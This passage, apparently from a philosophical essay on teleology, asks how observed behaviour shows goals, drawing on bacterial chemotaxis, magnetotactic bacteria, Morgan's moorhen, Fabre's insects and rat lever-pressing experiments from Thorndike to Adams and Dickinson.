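Adler also found that *E. coli* can be attracted to a sugar it cannot use. Mutants that lacked the three enzymes needed to break down galactose still gathered at it. Other mutants used a chemical normally but were not drawn to it. Adler concluded that bacteria detect the attractants themselves, through dedicated "chemoreceptors", and thought there were at least five kinds. The National Academy of Sciences' *Julius Adler* (2025), a memoir by his former student Gerald Hazelbauer, describes how the two later identified the galactose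 receptor as a protein that binds the sugar in the space between the cell's two membranes.

These results make it harder to say that the bacterium makes selective use of its surroundings. Selective use requires a response to inputs that serve the end state, and if the end state is growth, galactose doesn't serve it in a mutant that cannot digest the sugar. Redescribing the end state as "being surrounded by whatever binds to the receptors" would make the requirement empty, as it did with the magnet.

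A reasonable requirement is that the inputs an organism responds to should usually serve the end state in the kind of surroundings where it normally lives. Requiring a benefit every time would be too strict, since a robin that pecks at a painted berry is still looking for food. A normal *E. coli* cell's response to galactose meets this requirement, because the cell grows on the sugar that attracts it.

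An experiment Adler published in 1966 shows how an observer could check this. He put bacteria in the middle of a dish of soft jelly containing nutrients that attract them. By using up the nutrients around them, the cells created a gradient, which they followed outwards in a growing ring. Mutants that could swim but did not respond to the attractants stayed near the centre, where the food had run out. The response therefore brought normal cells to fresh food.

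Glycerol is less of a problem, because selective use does not require an organism to take up everything useful. A cow that eats grass may leave other edible plants alone. If the bacterium ignored most useful chemicals and gathered mainly at useless ones, that would be a good reason to say it was not selecting food.

Adler's rival hypothesis would also have been open to the objection that the bacterium selects a signal and gets the food by luck. Rebbapragada and colleagues reported in 1997 that *E. coli* also has a receptor, Aer, that responds to changes in the cell's own energy supply. This is compatible with Adler's finding that a chemical does not *have* to provide energy to attract the bacterium. A change in the energy supply is more closely connected with benefit than the shape of a sugar molecule is, but it is still a signal. A slow poison that the cell could burn as fuel would produce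 the same change and then kill the cell.

Every organism has the same limitation. An input can affect a body only through the properties the input has when it arrives, but its usefulness often depends on what happens later. People eat sweet things partly because sweetness usually goes with sugar, so they can be misled by saccharin, which is sweet but contains no sugar. If responding to a signal disqualified the bacterium, it would also disqualify the cow and the person.

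The mark still holds in this weaker form, but the observer can no longer find it in a single response. She has to decide which surroundings count as normal and then measure how often the signal and the benefit occur together there. An observer who saw only Adler's galactose mutants would see the same swimming towards galactose, but would find that the bacteria made no use of it.

### Bacteria that carry magnets

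In *Misrepresentation* (1986), the philosopher Fred Dretske discussed a case in which the signal can lead an organism to its death. Some bacteria that live in water contain magnetic crystals, which line the cell up with the earth's magnetic field. North of the equator, the field slopes down towards the north, so a bacterium that swims north along it also moves away from the oxygen-rich surface water that is toxic to it. South of the equator, the field slopes down towards the south, and the bacteria there usually swim south.

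A northern bacterium moved to a southern sea still swims north, which there takes it up into the oxygen. A bar magnet held near the cells and pointing the opposite way to the earth's field has a similar effect.

Dretske asked what the crystals have the function of indicating. If it is the direction of oxygen-free water, they indicate it wrongly in the southern sea. If it is only the direction of the local magnetic field, they work perfectly there, and the bacterium dies because that direction is no longer safe to follow. Dretske argued that the bacterium's need for water with little oxygen does not settle the question. He thought we have better grounds for an answer when an organism can detect the same thing in several ways and can learn new ones.

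An observer faces a similar problem in identifying the end state, which could be magnetic north, low oxygen or survival. She can start by finding out how much of the behaviour is due to the magnetic field alone. A dead cell still turns to line up with the field, as a compass needle does, but it does not travel along it, because the earth's field is far too uniform to pull such a small magnet noticeably in one direction. A living cell lines up in the same way but also swims north using its flagella, so the field alone explains only the turning.

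Comparing the living cell with the dead one doesn't show what the living cell is swimming towards, since a toy boat with a compass needle fixed to its hull could also travel north. To find out, the observer has to vary the oxygen and the magnetic field separately.

Richard Frankel and colleagues did this with a marine species in *Magneto-Aerotaxis in Marine Coccoid Bacteria* (1997). They put the cells in thin tubes that let oxygen in at one end. The cells gathered in a narrow band low in oxygen. Those that strayed into water with too much oxygen swam back along the magnetic field in one direction, and those that strayed into water with too little swam back in the other. When the researchers reversed the field, the cells on both sides of the band swam away from it.

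The band is strong evidence against magnetic north as the end state, because cells heading north would not have stopped there or turned back. It supports low oxygen as the end state, with the field aligning the cells along the line they swim. This helps the cells because they would otherwise have to search in three dimensions.

But the reversed field raises a difficulty, because the cells in the experiment made each error larger by responding to it, like the wrongly connected heat pump. They reach the right level of oxygen only while the field slopes the right way, and nothing in their behaviour corrects for a change in the slope. Someone who walks north because she thinks the village is there will turn round if she learns that it is to the south, which shows that walking north was only a means. The bacterium in the wrong hemisphere keeps following the field in the same direction, even though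 this no longer takes it to the right level of oxygen.

This difference is a reason to think that the bacterium pursues low oxygen less flexibly than a person pursues a destination. Low oxygen may still be the right description of its end state, just as a warm room is still the thermostat's end state when a lamp beside it makes it fail to keep the room warm. In both cases, the observer can state the conditions under which the system holds the end state.

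It is harder to tell whether the goal is low oxygen or survival. An experimenter could poison the low-oxygen water with something the bacteria cannot detect. If they gathered there and died, she would know that they were responding to oxygen and not to danger in general. But someone who thinks that survival is the goal could still say that the bacteria were seeking low oxygen in order to survive, and that the poison had made this a bad way to do so, just as insecticide makes following a scent a bad way for a moth to find a mate.

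The experiment cannot refute this reply, because the reply concerns why such bacteria respond to oxygen at all. Evidence about their ancestors could be relevant to that question, but, as with Okasha's plankton, the advantage that explains why a response evolved need not be the individual's goal. Observing a system can show which condition it tracks, within the range of circumstances tested, more easily than it can show what further goal that condition serves.

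### Field theory

In uniform water, a normal *E. coli* cell wanders at random, however good its receptors are. Nothing inside it indicates where there is more sugar. In *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, McShea and Babcock (2024) hold that, like the cell, goal-directed systems in general get their direction from outside themselves, a view they call field theory.

A field, in their sense, is a physical structure larger than the thing it guides, and it can influence that thing anywhere inside the field. For a bacterium, the field is the sugar gradient. For a homing torpedo, it is the sound spreading out from a ship. Dung beetles use the Milky Way to roll their balls in a straight line away from the dung pile, where other beetles might steal them. The field can also be inside an organism, as long as it surrounds the part it guides. In a fruit-fly embryo, chemical gradients that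 extend across many cells help determine where the head and limbs develop.

The size of the field explains plasticity and persistence. Since the gradient is present throughout the region, it can guide a bacterium from any starting point there (plasticity) and guide it again after a grain of sand knocks it off course (persistence). Similarly, a watch that receives a time signal from a phone corrects itself wherever its owner takes it, while a mechanical watch that runs slow stays slow. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology’s false dilemma*, add that plasticity and persistence are signs of goal-directedness and do not define it.

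They also think a goal-directed system must have some freedom, meaning movement that does not depend on the field. In *E. coli*, the gradient lengthens some of the runs, while the tumbles and the random choice of direction come from inside the cell. A ball rolling down a funnel has a simpler kind of freedom, because bumps in the surface can deflect it. In a tube only just wide enough for it, the ball cannot deviate, so they consider it hardly goal-directed.

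On this theory, goal-directedness increases with the number of levels at which fields guide smaller things nested inside larger ones, and with the number of such systems working side by side. A marble in a bowl has one level, because gravity guides it and nothing inside the marble affects its path. A bacterium has at least one more, because the gradient affects the cell and signals inside the cell affect its parts. A beetle has many levels, and separate systems for navigation, growth, hormones and repair.

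By the same reasoning, an iron filing near a magnet is slightly goal-directed, because the magnet's field surrounds the filing and draws it in from many starting points. The card that stops the filing would show how little the filing can overcome, but not that it has no goal. The difference between the filings and Romeo, which James treated as one of kind, becomes a very large difference of degree. A dead magnetic bacterium would also be slightly goal-directed, with alignment as its end state, and a living one would be more so.

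Many people will see this as a reason to reject the theory. Nagel and Bedau both wanted an account that excludes marbles, and field theory deliberately includes them. Babcock and McShea admit that the result is counterintuitive, but reply that their theory respects another intuition, that the ball in the funnel has a trace of something that the ball in the tight tube lacks. McShea and Babcock add that anyone who restricts goals to living things has to explain why goals appeared exactly when life did. A continuous scale lets researchers look for cases between simple physical systems and the first organisms.

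The comparison between the funnel and the tube makes a fair point about persistence, since a system that cannot go wrong cannot correct itself. But it doesn't show that the ball rolls in order to reach the bottom, and Perry's argument about tendencies gives a reason to doubt that it does. The appeal to degrees doesn't settle the matter either, because a property can come in degrees and still be absent from some things, as wealth is from a stone. The theory needs a reason to place marbles and filings just above zero instead of at zero, and being surrounded by a field seems too weak a reason.

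Counting levels is also an uncertain way to measure goal-directedness. Imagine a hollow ball in a bowl, with a magnet fixed inside it and some loose iron filings. Gravity guides the ball, and the magnet's field guides the filings. As the filings collect on the magnet, they shift the ball's weight and change the position in which it comes to rest, so the inner field affects the whole. The ball has more levels than a marble, but it hardly seems closer to having a goal. McShea and Babcock could require the inner field to help the ball reach its end state, but then the measure would depend on what the levels contribute, not just on how many there are.

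The idea that direction comes from the field needs a qualification too. Babcock and McShea accept that a bacterium must have the right internal mechanisms, and they are right that these contain no information about where the sugar is. But the gradient does not determine that the cell will move towards more sugar. A mutant without working receptors wanders about in the same gradient. *E. coli* also tends to swim *away* from some chemicals, such as the amino acid leucine, although a leucine gradient can have exactly the same shape as a sugar gradient.

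Northern and southern magnetic bacteria swim in opposite directions when they are in the same dish of oxygen-rich water and the same magnetic field. The field determines the line along which they swim, and each cell's structure determines which way along that line it goes. An observer who wants to know what a cell is swimming towards therefore has to study both the field and the cell. An ordinary iron filing has no such internal arrangement to reverse, so a magnet attracts it whichever way round it lies.

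## The moorhen's first dive

A bacterium inherits its way of finding food, and nobody thinks it pictures the sugar. Birds can learn and may well picture things, so when a bird does something useful, an observer has to ask whether it knew what would happen. An animal doing something for the first time cannot be remembering how the same act turned out before, which removes part of the doubt.

*Instinct and Experience* describes a moorhen, one of two that Morgan had hatched in an incubator and watched almost from hour to hour. At about nine weeks old, it was swimming in a pool at the bend of a Yorkshire stream when a rough-haired puppy ran down from a nearby farm, barking, and made a clumsy feint at it from the bank. The bird dived at once and soon put its head just above the water, under the overhanging bank. Morgan had often tried to coax or frighten it into diving, in the stream and in a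 large bath, but had never succeeded. Yet he judged this first dive "absolutely true to type".

The bird was hatched in an incubator, so it had no parents to copy, and Morgan had followed it closely enough to be confident that it had never dived before. But it already had experience of water. Morgan (1900) writes in *Animal Behaviour* that some weeks earlier the same bird had walked into the fast part of a stream and bathed thoroughly, dipping its head well under. It had also been swimming for two months. Morgan writes in *Habit and Instinct* that young moorhens swim accurately as soon as they have recovered from hatching.

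Morgan therefore claimed only that the particular combination of actions in a dive came from an inherited arrangement of the nervous system, not that experience played no part. A diving bird has to do more than swim under water. It also has to stretch out its neck, hold its body differently, change the stroke of its legs and adjust its breathing.

Morgan saw only one first dive, and he had not planned it. He could not tell whether the puppy's barking, the sight of it or its sudden movement had made the bird dive. It is also unclear why his own attempts to make it dive had failed. The bird was probably not too young, since a friend of his had seen a chick no more than a day old dive under a log. Perhaps a hand-reared moorhen did not find him very frightening.

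The Duke of Argyll had described a similar event in a young dipper, a bird that hunts for food under water. The nestling had never been in water until it stumbled into a pool while trying to escape capture. It paused, as if surprised, then dived as easily as its parents, using its wings to swim. It stayed among the weeds for so long that the Duke thought it had drowned, but it came up unharmed.

Each case helps exclude an explanation that the other leaves open. The moorhen had plenty of practice at swimming but no parents to watch. The dipper had never swum, but it grew up in a wild nest and might have seen its parents enter the water. It is unlikely that practice explains the moorhen's dive and imitation the dipper's, so inheritance is the better explanation of both. But the dipper was already in the pool when it dived, and the touch of the water may have been enough to make it swim. The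 moorhen was used to the water and dived only when the puppy appeared.

### The three marks in a single dive

The dive seems to show all three marks. It suits the circumstances, since a dog on the bank cannot easily catch a bird under water. Its components are co-adapted, because strong leg strokes and holding its breath hide the bird only when it does both together. It also looks selective, since the bird dived in response to the puppy but not to Morgan, and it came up under cover.

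The evidence that the moorhen selected cover is weaker than it looks, because in Morgan's 1900 account the bird was in a narrow part of the stream between steep banks, and would soon have reached one by swimming in almost any direction across the current. To test whether moorhens make for cover, an experimenter could use a wide pool with cover on one side, and change the side from trial to trial. She would need many hand-reared birds, because each has only one first dive. She would also need them to test whether the dive is adapted in Perry's stricter sense, for example whether a bird stays hidden longer when the danger lasts longer.

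Suppose these experiments showed that the moorhen's dive had all three marks. The bird would have shown them without any experience of diving from which to foresee the result. This would not quite prove that it foresaw nothing. Someone who has never jumped a ditch can picture landing on the far side, because she has jumped over other things. The moorhen had put its head under water before, but it is hard to see how bathing could have taught it that it could escape from a dog by diving.

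Morgan found evidence in other birds that they inherit ways of moving, but not knowledge of what the movements are for. He put a shallow tin of water among some chicks, and several ran through it repeatedly without taking any notice of it. After about an hour, one standing in the tin pecked at its own toes. As soon as it felt water in its bill, it lifted its head and drank in the normal way. Another chick discovered the water by pecking at a bubble. The chicks could already drink, but they apparently did not recognise water by sight.

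### The symposium of 1910

In the summer of 1910, three learned societies held a joint meeting in London on instinct and intelligence, and the *British Journal of Psychology* printed the papers in October. Morgan's paper centred on the moorhen. He thought instinct and intelligence had worked together in the dive, but that one could still distinguish what each contributed. Drever (1917) reports in *Instinct in Man* that Morgan called behaviour instinctive if it depends entirely on how heredity has built the nervous system, and intelligent if it also depends on how the animal's own experience has changed that system.

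On the account in *Instinct and Experience*, the moorhen could foresee the end of its second dive but not of its first. Suppose that an experience has six stages, *a* to *f*. When the bird reaches *d* for the first time, it is still affected by *a*, *b* and *c*, but it has no reason to expect *e* and *f*. The next time, *d* revives something of the earlier *e* and *f*, so the bird expects them before they come. Morgan called behaviour intelligent when such an expectation helps to determine it.

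The philosopher G. F. Stout objected that learning could not begin in this way. If the first dive consisted only of blind sensation and feeling, reviving it would only bring back more of the same. Drever describes how Stout used one of Morgan's own examples against him. A chick had learned to pick pieces of yolk out of the white of an egg. Bits of orange peel, cut to look like yolk, then replaced the yolk. The chick seized a piece and dropped it, seized another, held it for a moment and dropped that too. After this it would not touch the peel. When real yolk came back, the chick left it alone for a while, then looked at it doubtfully, pecked without taking any, and finally ate.

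Stout argued that if the old sensations had merely joined the new ones, the chick's old reactions would have combined where they were compatible and cancelled out where they were not. Instead, the chick changed its whole approach to the food. He concluded that instinctive behaviour involves some intelligence from the start, although he still wanted to use the word "instinct" for forms of behaviour that are definite from birth.

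Drever agreed with most of this criticism, and added that an animal must do more than have one experience after another. For example, a cyclist listening to a lark hurries to the side of the road when a car comes round the bend. He experiences this movement as a response to the car and not to the lark, although he heard the lark first. If a trout had leapt between the puppy's feint and the dive, the moorhen would presumably still have connected its dive with the puppy.

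Stout and Drever make a good case that, to learn from an episode, an animal has to connect what it did with what prompted it and what resulted. But it can make these connections during and after the act. The chick found out what orange peel was like only after seizing some. Similarly, the moorhen could have learned from its dive without foreseeing how it would end.

In *Instinct and intelligence*, the psychologist C. S. Myers (1910) rejected the division between the two factors. In passages that Morgan quotes, he held that instinct and intelligence are one process seen from two standpoints. The animal experiences its own behaviour, however imperfectly, as intelligent and directed to an end, while someone watching sees the same behaviour, however imperfectly, as instinctive and mechanical. William McDougall, another psychologist at the symposium, largely agreed.

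James compared the frog and the air bubbles from the outside and found that only the frog went down to get out. This counts against Myers's claim that an outside view shows only mechanism, which would mean that no observable mark could be evidence of a goal. Myers also held, as Morgan reports, that ends exist throughout the universe "if only we view the Universe as a huge organism", but then having an end would not distinguish the moorhen from the stream.

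Morgan replied that he too believed in a single mechanism for the *consciousness* of an instinctive act, which he located in the cerebral cortex, but he thought that lower parts of the brain determined the form of the movement. The cortex at first only registered the movement, and began to guide behaviour once the animal had some experience. He admitted in *Instinct and Experience* that he did not know whether a moorhen without its cerebral hemispheres would have dived. Even if it had, this would not show that a normal bird dives without foresight, because both parts of a normal bird's brain are at work.

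### Responding before the harm arrives

Perry's account of such behaviour does not depend on what the bird felt. The dive is a preparatory adjustment, like the migrating bird's flight south. Perry also gave the example of an animal that runs from an enemy that is still some way off. A thermostat responds to a fall in temperature that has already begun, but a moorhen that waited for the puppy to bite would have dived too late.

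He labelled the stages of a change in the surroundings *E*₁ to *E*ₙ and the stages of the response *R*₁ to *R*ₙ. At *E*₁ the puppy has only just appeared and has done no harm, so the start of the dive, *R*₁, has nothing to cancel. But the escape as a whole makes up for the pursuit as a whole. If the puppy needs two seconds to reach the bird and the bird needs one second to get out of reach, the bird has a second to spare if it starts at once, but if it waits until the puppy is half a second away, the puppy reaches it before it can escape.

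An observer therefore has to compare the whole escape with the whole pursuit, rather than check for compensation from moment to moment as she can with a heater. If the response succeeds, the harm never occurs, so to find out what the response prevents, she also needs to see what happens to birds that respond late or not at all.

Perry based this account on Lillie's study of how animals prepare for winter. Frogs hibernate, squirrels store food and some insects spin cocoons. Lillie noticed that in every case only part of the situation, often an inconspicuous part, triggers the behaviour. The moorhen likewise responded to a sight or a sound rather than to the danger itself. Morgan's puppy was gambolling about and may have meant no harm.

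Perry called behaviour of this kind automatic, because one can deduce the response from the stimulus and a constant rule, as with a thermostat. On his view, the dive fits its result, safety, but does not occur because of it. An experimenter can test whether an act depends on its result by changing that result, but not in a first performance, because the animal has not yet experienced any result of the act.

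Perry accepted that natural selection might have produced such mechanisms. If diving saved some of the moorhen's ancestors, that may help explain why this bird was ready to dive, but it would not make this particular dive depend on its own result.

His definition of "automatic" is too broad, because a trained sheepdog's behaviour presumably follows some rule too, if the rule can take account of everything the dog has learned. His argument depends on whether the rule has to refer to the result. "Dive when something large moves suddenly on the bank" does not refer to safety, and nothing Morgan saw requires a rule that does.

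### Thomson's grades of purpose

Thomson agreed that much animal behaviour involves no clear view of its end, but he thought it still had some kind of purpose. A bee collecting honey for the first time is in a world it has never seen. It cannot have a plan, and he doubted that it even pictures what it is working for. Yet we can understand the order of its acts only by relating them to a later result. *Adaptiveness and Purposiveness* calls this "instinctive purposiveness".

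The bee belongs to the second of four grades. The lowest is "organic purposiveness", the sustained effort of a brainless animal such as the starfish. In the third grade, "perceptual purposefulness", animals and people have a picture of something they want. For example, a man collects stones for months because he can already picture the rockery he will build. In the highest grade, "conceptual purposefulness", a person acts on an idea, such as saving energy today for a difficult task tomorrow.

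A bird building its first nest is hard to classify. It may line the nest with more than two thousand feathers and cover the outside with lichen, and none of this work is useful until the nest is finished. But the bird follows its routine so rigidly that the nest sometimes suffers. Thomson classed this behaviour as purposiveness and described it as "an instinctive routine with a spice of intelligence". The moorhen's dive probably belongs in the same class, since Morgan also found both instinct and intelligence in it.

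Comparing an animal's brain with ours, as Thomson did, does little to show whether the animal used foresight in a particular act. A bird might be capable of foresight and still dive without using it, just as people can plan but blink without planning to when something flies at their eyes.

Thomson and Perry could agree on everything an observer would see in the dive and still disagree about whether to call it purposive, because they used the word differently. Thomson saw deliberate planning as a specialised form of the effort found in the starfish, and thought that an act that once needed a clear purpose could become routine, so it made sense to him to use related words for all of them. Perry reserved "purposive" for behaviour that can change.

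Thomson found it hard to explain why digger wasps provide for offspring they never see. He guessed that each wasp gets some small reward, and he later thought that two other biologists, Roubaud and Wheeler, had confirmed this. Roubaud found that the grubs fed by certain tropical wasps give the adults drops of a liquid the adults are very fond of. Wheeler found a similar exchange between ants and their grubs.

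But those insects live with the grubs they feed. A digger wasp that dies before its young appear gets nothing from them, so these discoveries don't solve the original puzzle. Also, if the tropical wasps feed the grubs to get the liquid, raising the next generation may not be their goal, even though it is the most noticeable result.

### Whether a goal requires foresight

Some philosophers would say that an instinct without foresight has no goal. C. J. Ducasse argued in 1925 that an act is purposive only if the agent wants a certain result, believes that the act will bring it about, and acts because of that desire and belief. Woodfield, in *Teleology* (1976), also took desire as the central case, but he allowed a wider sense in which a system can have a goal if it has an inner state sufficiently like a desire.

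The best argument for requiring foresight starts from the fact that every act has many results. The moorhen got wet, disturbed the water, moved nearer to the bank and got away from the puppy. If it dived for the sake of getting away, something must pick out that result from the others. The escape itself cannot have done so, because it had not happened yet and might never have happened. An idea of escaping could, because it would exist before the dive, would be about that result and no other, and would still be there if the dive failed.

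This is a convincing account of someone who ducks behind a wall to avoid a person she owes money to. Applied to the moorhen, it leaves two options. The first is that the bird had an idea of escaping under water. It could hardly have learned this idea, so it would have to have inherited it, but the chicks that ran through their drinking water are evidence against such inherited knowledge.

The yucca moth is an even harder case. In Morgan's summary, the moth emerges when the yucca's flowers open, each for a single night. She gathers pollen from one flower, kneads it into a pellet and carries it to another, where she lays her eggs among the ovules, which can become seeds. She then stuffs the pollen into the top of the pistil, fertilising the ovules. They would not develop otherwise, and her grubs eat nothing else. Each grub eats about twenty of the two hundred or so ovules, which leaves plenty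 to produce seed. The moth does all this once, with no chance to learn it from others. To foresee the result, she would have to hatch already knowing how plants reproduce.

The other option is to accept that the first dive had no goal. This is not absurd, because two acts can look the same and have different causes. Films of the first and tenth dives might then be indistinguishable, although the bird had a goal only in the tenth. The defender of foresight would still have to explain why the first dive fitted the danger so well, and requiring foresight does not help with that. Inheritance and selection explain it, whether or not we say the dive had a goal.

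Morgan is now best known for Morgan's Canon, the rule that we should not explain an animal's activity by a higher mental process if it can fairly be explained by a lower one. The rule counts against crediting the moorhen with foresight, but it does not settle whether having a goal requires foresight.

Woodfield's wider sense suggests another way for something in the bird to pick out one result. Morgan thought that many instinctive acts begin with a vague need, and that the animal finds out what it needs only when something satisfies it. If fright keeps the moorhen hidden and fades once the puppy has gone, then getting away differs from the dive's other results because it ends the state driving the behaviour. Getting wet does not end that state, since a wet bird would go on hiding while the puppy was still on the bank. An observer could test whether fright works this way by varying how long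 the puppy stays.

A defender of foresight could object that the fright signals when to stop but does not represent escape or aim at it. This is true if aiming means having the result in mind. But the original question was what could pick out one result from many, and a need that only one of them satisfies is a reasonable answer.

### The goose, the bee and the wasp

If an animal acts to achieve some end, we might expect it to stop when the end is already achieved and to change what it does when the end is out of reach. Many instinctive animals do neither, which seems to support Perry's view that they act because of the stimulus.

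Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen described the most famous example in 1938. When a greylag goose sees an egg outside her nest, she stretches out her neck, puts her bill beyond the egg and rolls the egg back, moving her bill from side to side to keep it from slipping away. If the egg disappears after she has started, she usually goes on drawing her bill back to the nest but largely stops moving it from side to side.

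Once the goose has begun pulling backward, she continues with or without an egg, but her sideways corrections depend on how the egg is rolling. If the egg slips away but stays in sight, she may settle on the nest, notice the egg and try again. An observer who saw only the empty pull would conclude that the goose was not trying to retrieve the egg, but one who kept watching might see her persist until it was in the nest.

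Morgan reports similar observations of the mason bee by the French naturalist J. H. Fabre. The bee builds a cell, stocks it with honey and pollen, lays an egg and seals it. Fabre took away a cell that a bee had only begun and gave her a finished one that already held some food. She went on building until the walls were up to a third higher than usual, and only then began to stock it. Some other bees, which lost their cells while stocking them, broke into a completed cell and kept adding food, although it already contained enough.

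The bees that broke into another cell had found a new way to continue after losing the old one, and they eventually laid their eggs in a stocked cell. But they failed to skip a stage that had become unnecessary. Morgan judged that the order of stages strongly influences what such insects do but is "not absolute".

The digger wasp has become the standard example of mindless instinct. She brings a paralysed cricket to the entrance of her burrow, leaves it there while she goes in to inspect, then comes out and drags it inside. If someone moves the cricket a few centimetres while she is underground, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. Fabre reported moving one wasp's cricket about forty times, and she never took it straight in.

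Fred Keijzer (2013) traced the story through decades of retelling by scientists and philosophers and showed that they had oversimplified it. When Fabre repeated the experiment in another colony, the wasps inspected the burrow again only two or three times and then dragged the cricket straight in. Most later writers left this out. The story had become popular as proof that an insect which looks purposeful is really following a fixed program, and the wasps that changed their behaviour did not fit that claim.

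The wasp may also have good reason to inspect her burrow again after retrieving the cricket, because an intruder could have entered while she was away. Other insects often take advantage of stored food, and Morgan mentions that the mason bee's supplies feed the larvae of some sixteen species of intruder. Forty inspections in a row are hard to justify, but a wasp in the wild is unlikely to meet anything that keeps moving her cricket.

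Rigidity is therefore better evidence about how an animal pursues an end than about whether it has one. People can be rigid too: during a power cut, someone who knows there is no electricity may still press the light switch on entering a room, and nobody concludes that she never presses it in order to see. Her habit once depended on its result, because she would not have acquired it if the switch had never worked. The wasps of Fabre's second colony changed their behaviour in response to what had just happened to them, which a bird on its first dive has had no chance to do.

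## The rat that stops pressing the lever

A rat that has earned food by pressing a lever has experienced the result of a press, so an experimenter can change the result and see whether the rat changes its behaviour. If the rat loses its appetite for the food and then presses less, this is evidence that it had been pressing to get the food. Psychologists arrived at this test after several simpler attempts to define purpose by behaviour.

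### Russell's behaviour-cycle

In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), the philosopher Bertrand Russell (not the biologist E. S. Russell, who listed five marks of directive activity) began by noting that we can tell roughly what animals want by watching them. A hungry animal is restless, sniffs about, hurries to any food it detects, eats, and may then go to sleep. Most people would say they infer hunger in the animal's mind and use it to predict what the animal will do. Russell thought this inference was unnecessary and proposed using the word "hunger" for the observable pattern itself.

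Russell defines a behaviour-cycle as a series of voluntary or reflex movements that tends to cause a certain result and continues until it does, unless death, an accident or a new cycle interrupts it. The purpose of the cycle is the result that ends it, normally by bringing a period of rest, and the animal "desires" that result while the cycle lasts. The result can be more or less specific. Russell notes that hunger requires only food in general, but the sight of a particular piece of food can start a cycle that ends only when the animal eats that piece.

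In Russell's account, discomfort pushes the animal into action, and no idea of food has to attract it. People can therefore be wrong about what they want. Russell called a desire conscious only if it came with a true belief about what would end the discomfort. Someone who hates a criminal may sincerely believe he wants punishment to reform the man, but his actions are better suited to hurting him. Russell thought an outside observer was often a better judge of such cases than the person himself.

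In *Philosophical Remarks*, written around 1930, Ludwig Wittgenstein objected that Russell's theory misidentifies what a person wants. If he wanted an apple and someone took away his appetite by punching him in the stomach, the theory would imply that he had wanted the punch. Russell could try to count the punch as an accident, which he defined as a purely physical force causing mechanical movement, as in a fall. But a pill that suppressed the appetite would cause no such movement, and wanting an apple does not mean wanting the pill.

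In *Instinct and Purpose* (1920), the psychologist E. C. Tolman had already suggested a better way to exclude the punch. A hungry cat struggling to get out of a cage may stop because its bruises have frightened it or it is exhausted. Tolman held that its drive to get food has then given way to something else without being satisfied. A purpose is fulfilled only if one of the acts it set off removes the purpose's cause. The punch is someone else's act, so it does not fulfil the wish for an apple.

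But suppose a hungry rat eats bait that makes it sick, and the sickness takes away its appetite. The rat's own eating has ended its hunger, so Tolman's condition does not exclude sickness as the purpose. A better reason to exclude it is that the rat will avoid the bait in future. Russell made a similar point about an animal that falls off a cliff. It may struggle until it lands and then lie still, as if it had been trying to reach the ground. One reason we don't call reaching the ground its purpose, he suggested, is that an animal that survives a fall tends not to repeat it.

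### Docility

Perry made this kind of evidence central in *Docility and Purposiveness* (1918), where "docility" means the ability to learn. The standard example was a hungry kitten that the psychologist Edward Thorndike shut in a box with food outside. The kitten clawed, bit and squeezed at everything for eight or ten minutes, until one of its movements happened to pull a loop or lift a latch and open the door. Over repeated trials, it opened the door sooner and stopped making the useless movements. Perry had denied that a thermostat's response occurs because of its result, but he thought the kitten's successful movement did, since the kitten kept that movement because it worked and dropped the others.

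Tolman thought Perry was asking for too much. If a kitten struggled on each trial until it got out, Tolman would say it struggled *in order* to get out, even if it never got any faster. He assumed that every movement had an ordinary cause. One movement brings the kitten up against a new part of the box, which prompts another. Hunger puts the kitten into an internal state that he called a "determining adjustment". This state makes certain kinds of movement more likely, and it normally lasts until one of them leads to food and removes the hunger.

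E. P. Swindle watched a zoo bird that was just as disorderly when building its nest. It bit at the air and dropped twigs, and when it tugged at one twig it pulled many others out with it, but the finished nest was neat.

Tolman took the kitten to be struggling for food, but Thorndike, in the passage Tolman quotes, wrote that it did not pay much attention to the food and seemed simply to be trying to escape. Because the kitten both gets out and eats, its success does not show which it was struggling for. An experimenter could find out by feeding the kitten beforehand. If it struggled just as hard when full, it was probably trying to get out.

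In *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men* (1932), Tolman moved closer to Perry's view. He now held that behaviour shows a purpose if the animal is ready to try other ways of reaching an end and to settle on the more efficient ones. This readiness to learn is good evidence that success affects what an animal does, but success might have this effect in two ways.

Thorndike thought that a satisfying result strengthens the connection between a situation and the movement that preceded the result. If that is all that happens, the food helps create a habit of pulling the loop in that box, but the kitten learns nothing about the food. It would pull the loop just as readily even if it had come to loathe the food. The kitten may instead learn that pulling the loop leads to food, and pull it when it wants food. Both explanations predict that the kitten will get faster with practice.

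Tolman tried to separate them. In 1933 he described rats that had learned to run to a compartment for food and had then received a shock there. When he put them back at the start, they ran straight in again, contrary to his theory's prediction. Other experimenters later found that rats did hesitate under somewhat different conditions, so the evidence was mixed for a long time.

### Acting because of the result

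Philosophers meanwhile worked out what it would mean for behaviour to occur because of its result. In *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), Charles Taylor argued that we explain an act by its goal when we say that it occurred because the situation required it if the goal was to come about. Larry Wright gave a similar account in *Teleological Explanations* (1976). A system does *B* for the sake of *G* if two conditions hold:

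1. *B* tends to bring about *G*.
2. *B* occurs because it tends to bring about *G*.

Wright asked only for a tendency, since a situation rarely requires one particular act. A rabbit may be able to escape a fox by running or by hiding, so neither is required.

Many processes without goals meet the first condition. Rolling downhill tends to bring a stone to the valley, but the stone does not roll *because* rolling has that tendency. The second condition is compatible with causes coming before their effects, because if the feeder is working, pressing the lever already tends to produce food before any food arrives. Taylor emphasised that an observer can establish which act a situation requires before seeing whether the animal performs it.

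Following this account, an experimenter could stop lever presses from producing food, make another action, such as pulling a chain, produce it instead, or leave the feeder alone and make the food unwanted. If the rat presses because pressing leads to food that it wants, it should press less in each case, and start pulling the chain when that produces food. The experimenter would also need to control for general activity, since a hungry rat may move around more and bump into the lever more often. She could add a second lever that does nothing and see whether the rat presses that one more too.

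The "because" in Wright's formula can refer to different periods. Moorhens may dive because diving saved their ancestors, and a rat may press a lever out of habit because pressing produced food last week. In a sense, both act because of what such acts tend to bring about, but neither need respond if the result changes today. The formula covers both cases, so it does not distinguish a habit from an act that depends on its current result.

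The formula may also be too broad in another way. Bedau describes a stick that floats down a stream, touches a rock and creates a backwash that pins it there. The backwash tends to keep the stick pinned, and the stick goes on creating the backwash because it stays pinned. If the backwash stopped holding it, the stick would drift away. But nobody thinks that the stick has the goal of staying by the rock. An experimenter can change how much a rat wants its food while leaving its surroundings as they were, but the stick has nothing corresponding to a desire to stay that could be changed without altering the water or the rock.

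### Spoiling the food

In *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), C. D. Adams and Anthony Dickinson fed hungry rats two kinds of pellet, one made of sugar and the other of mixed ingredients. The rats earned one kind by pressing a lever and received the other from time to time regardless of what they did.

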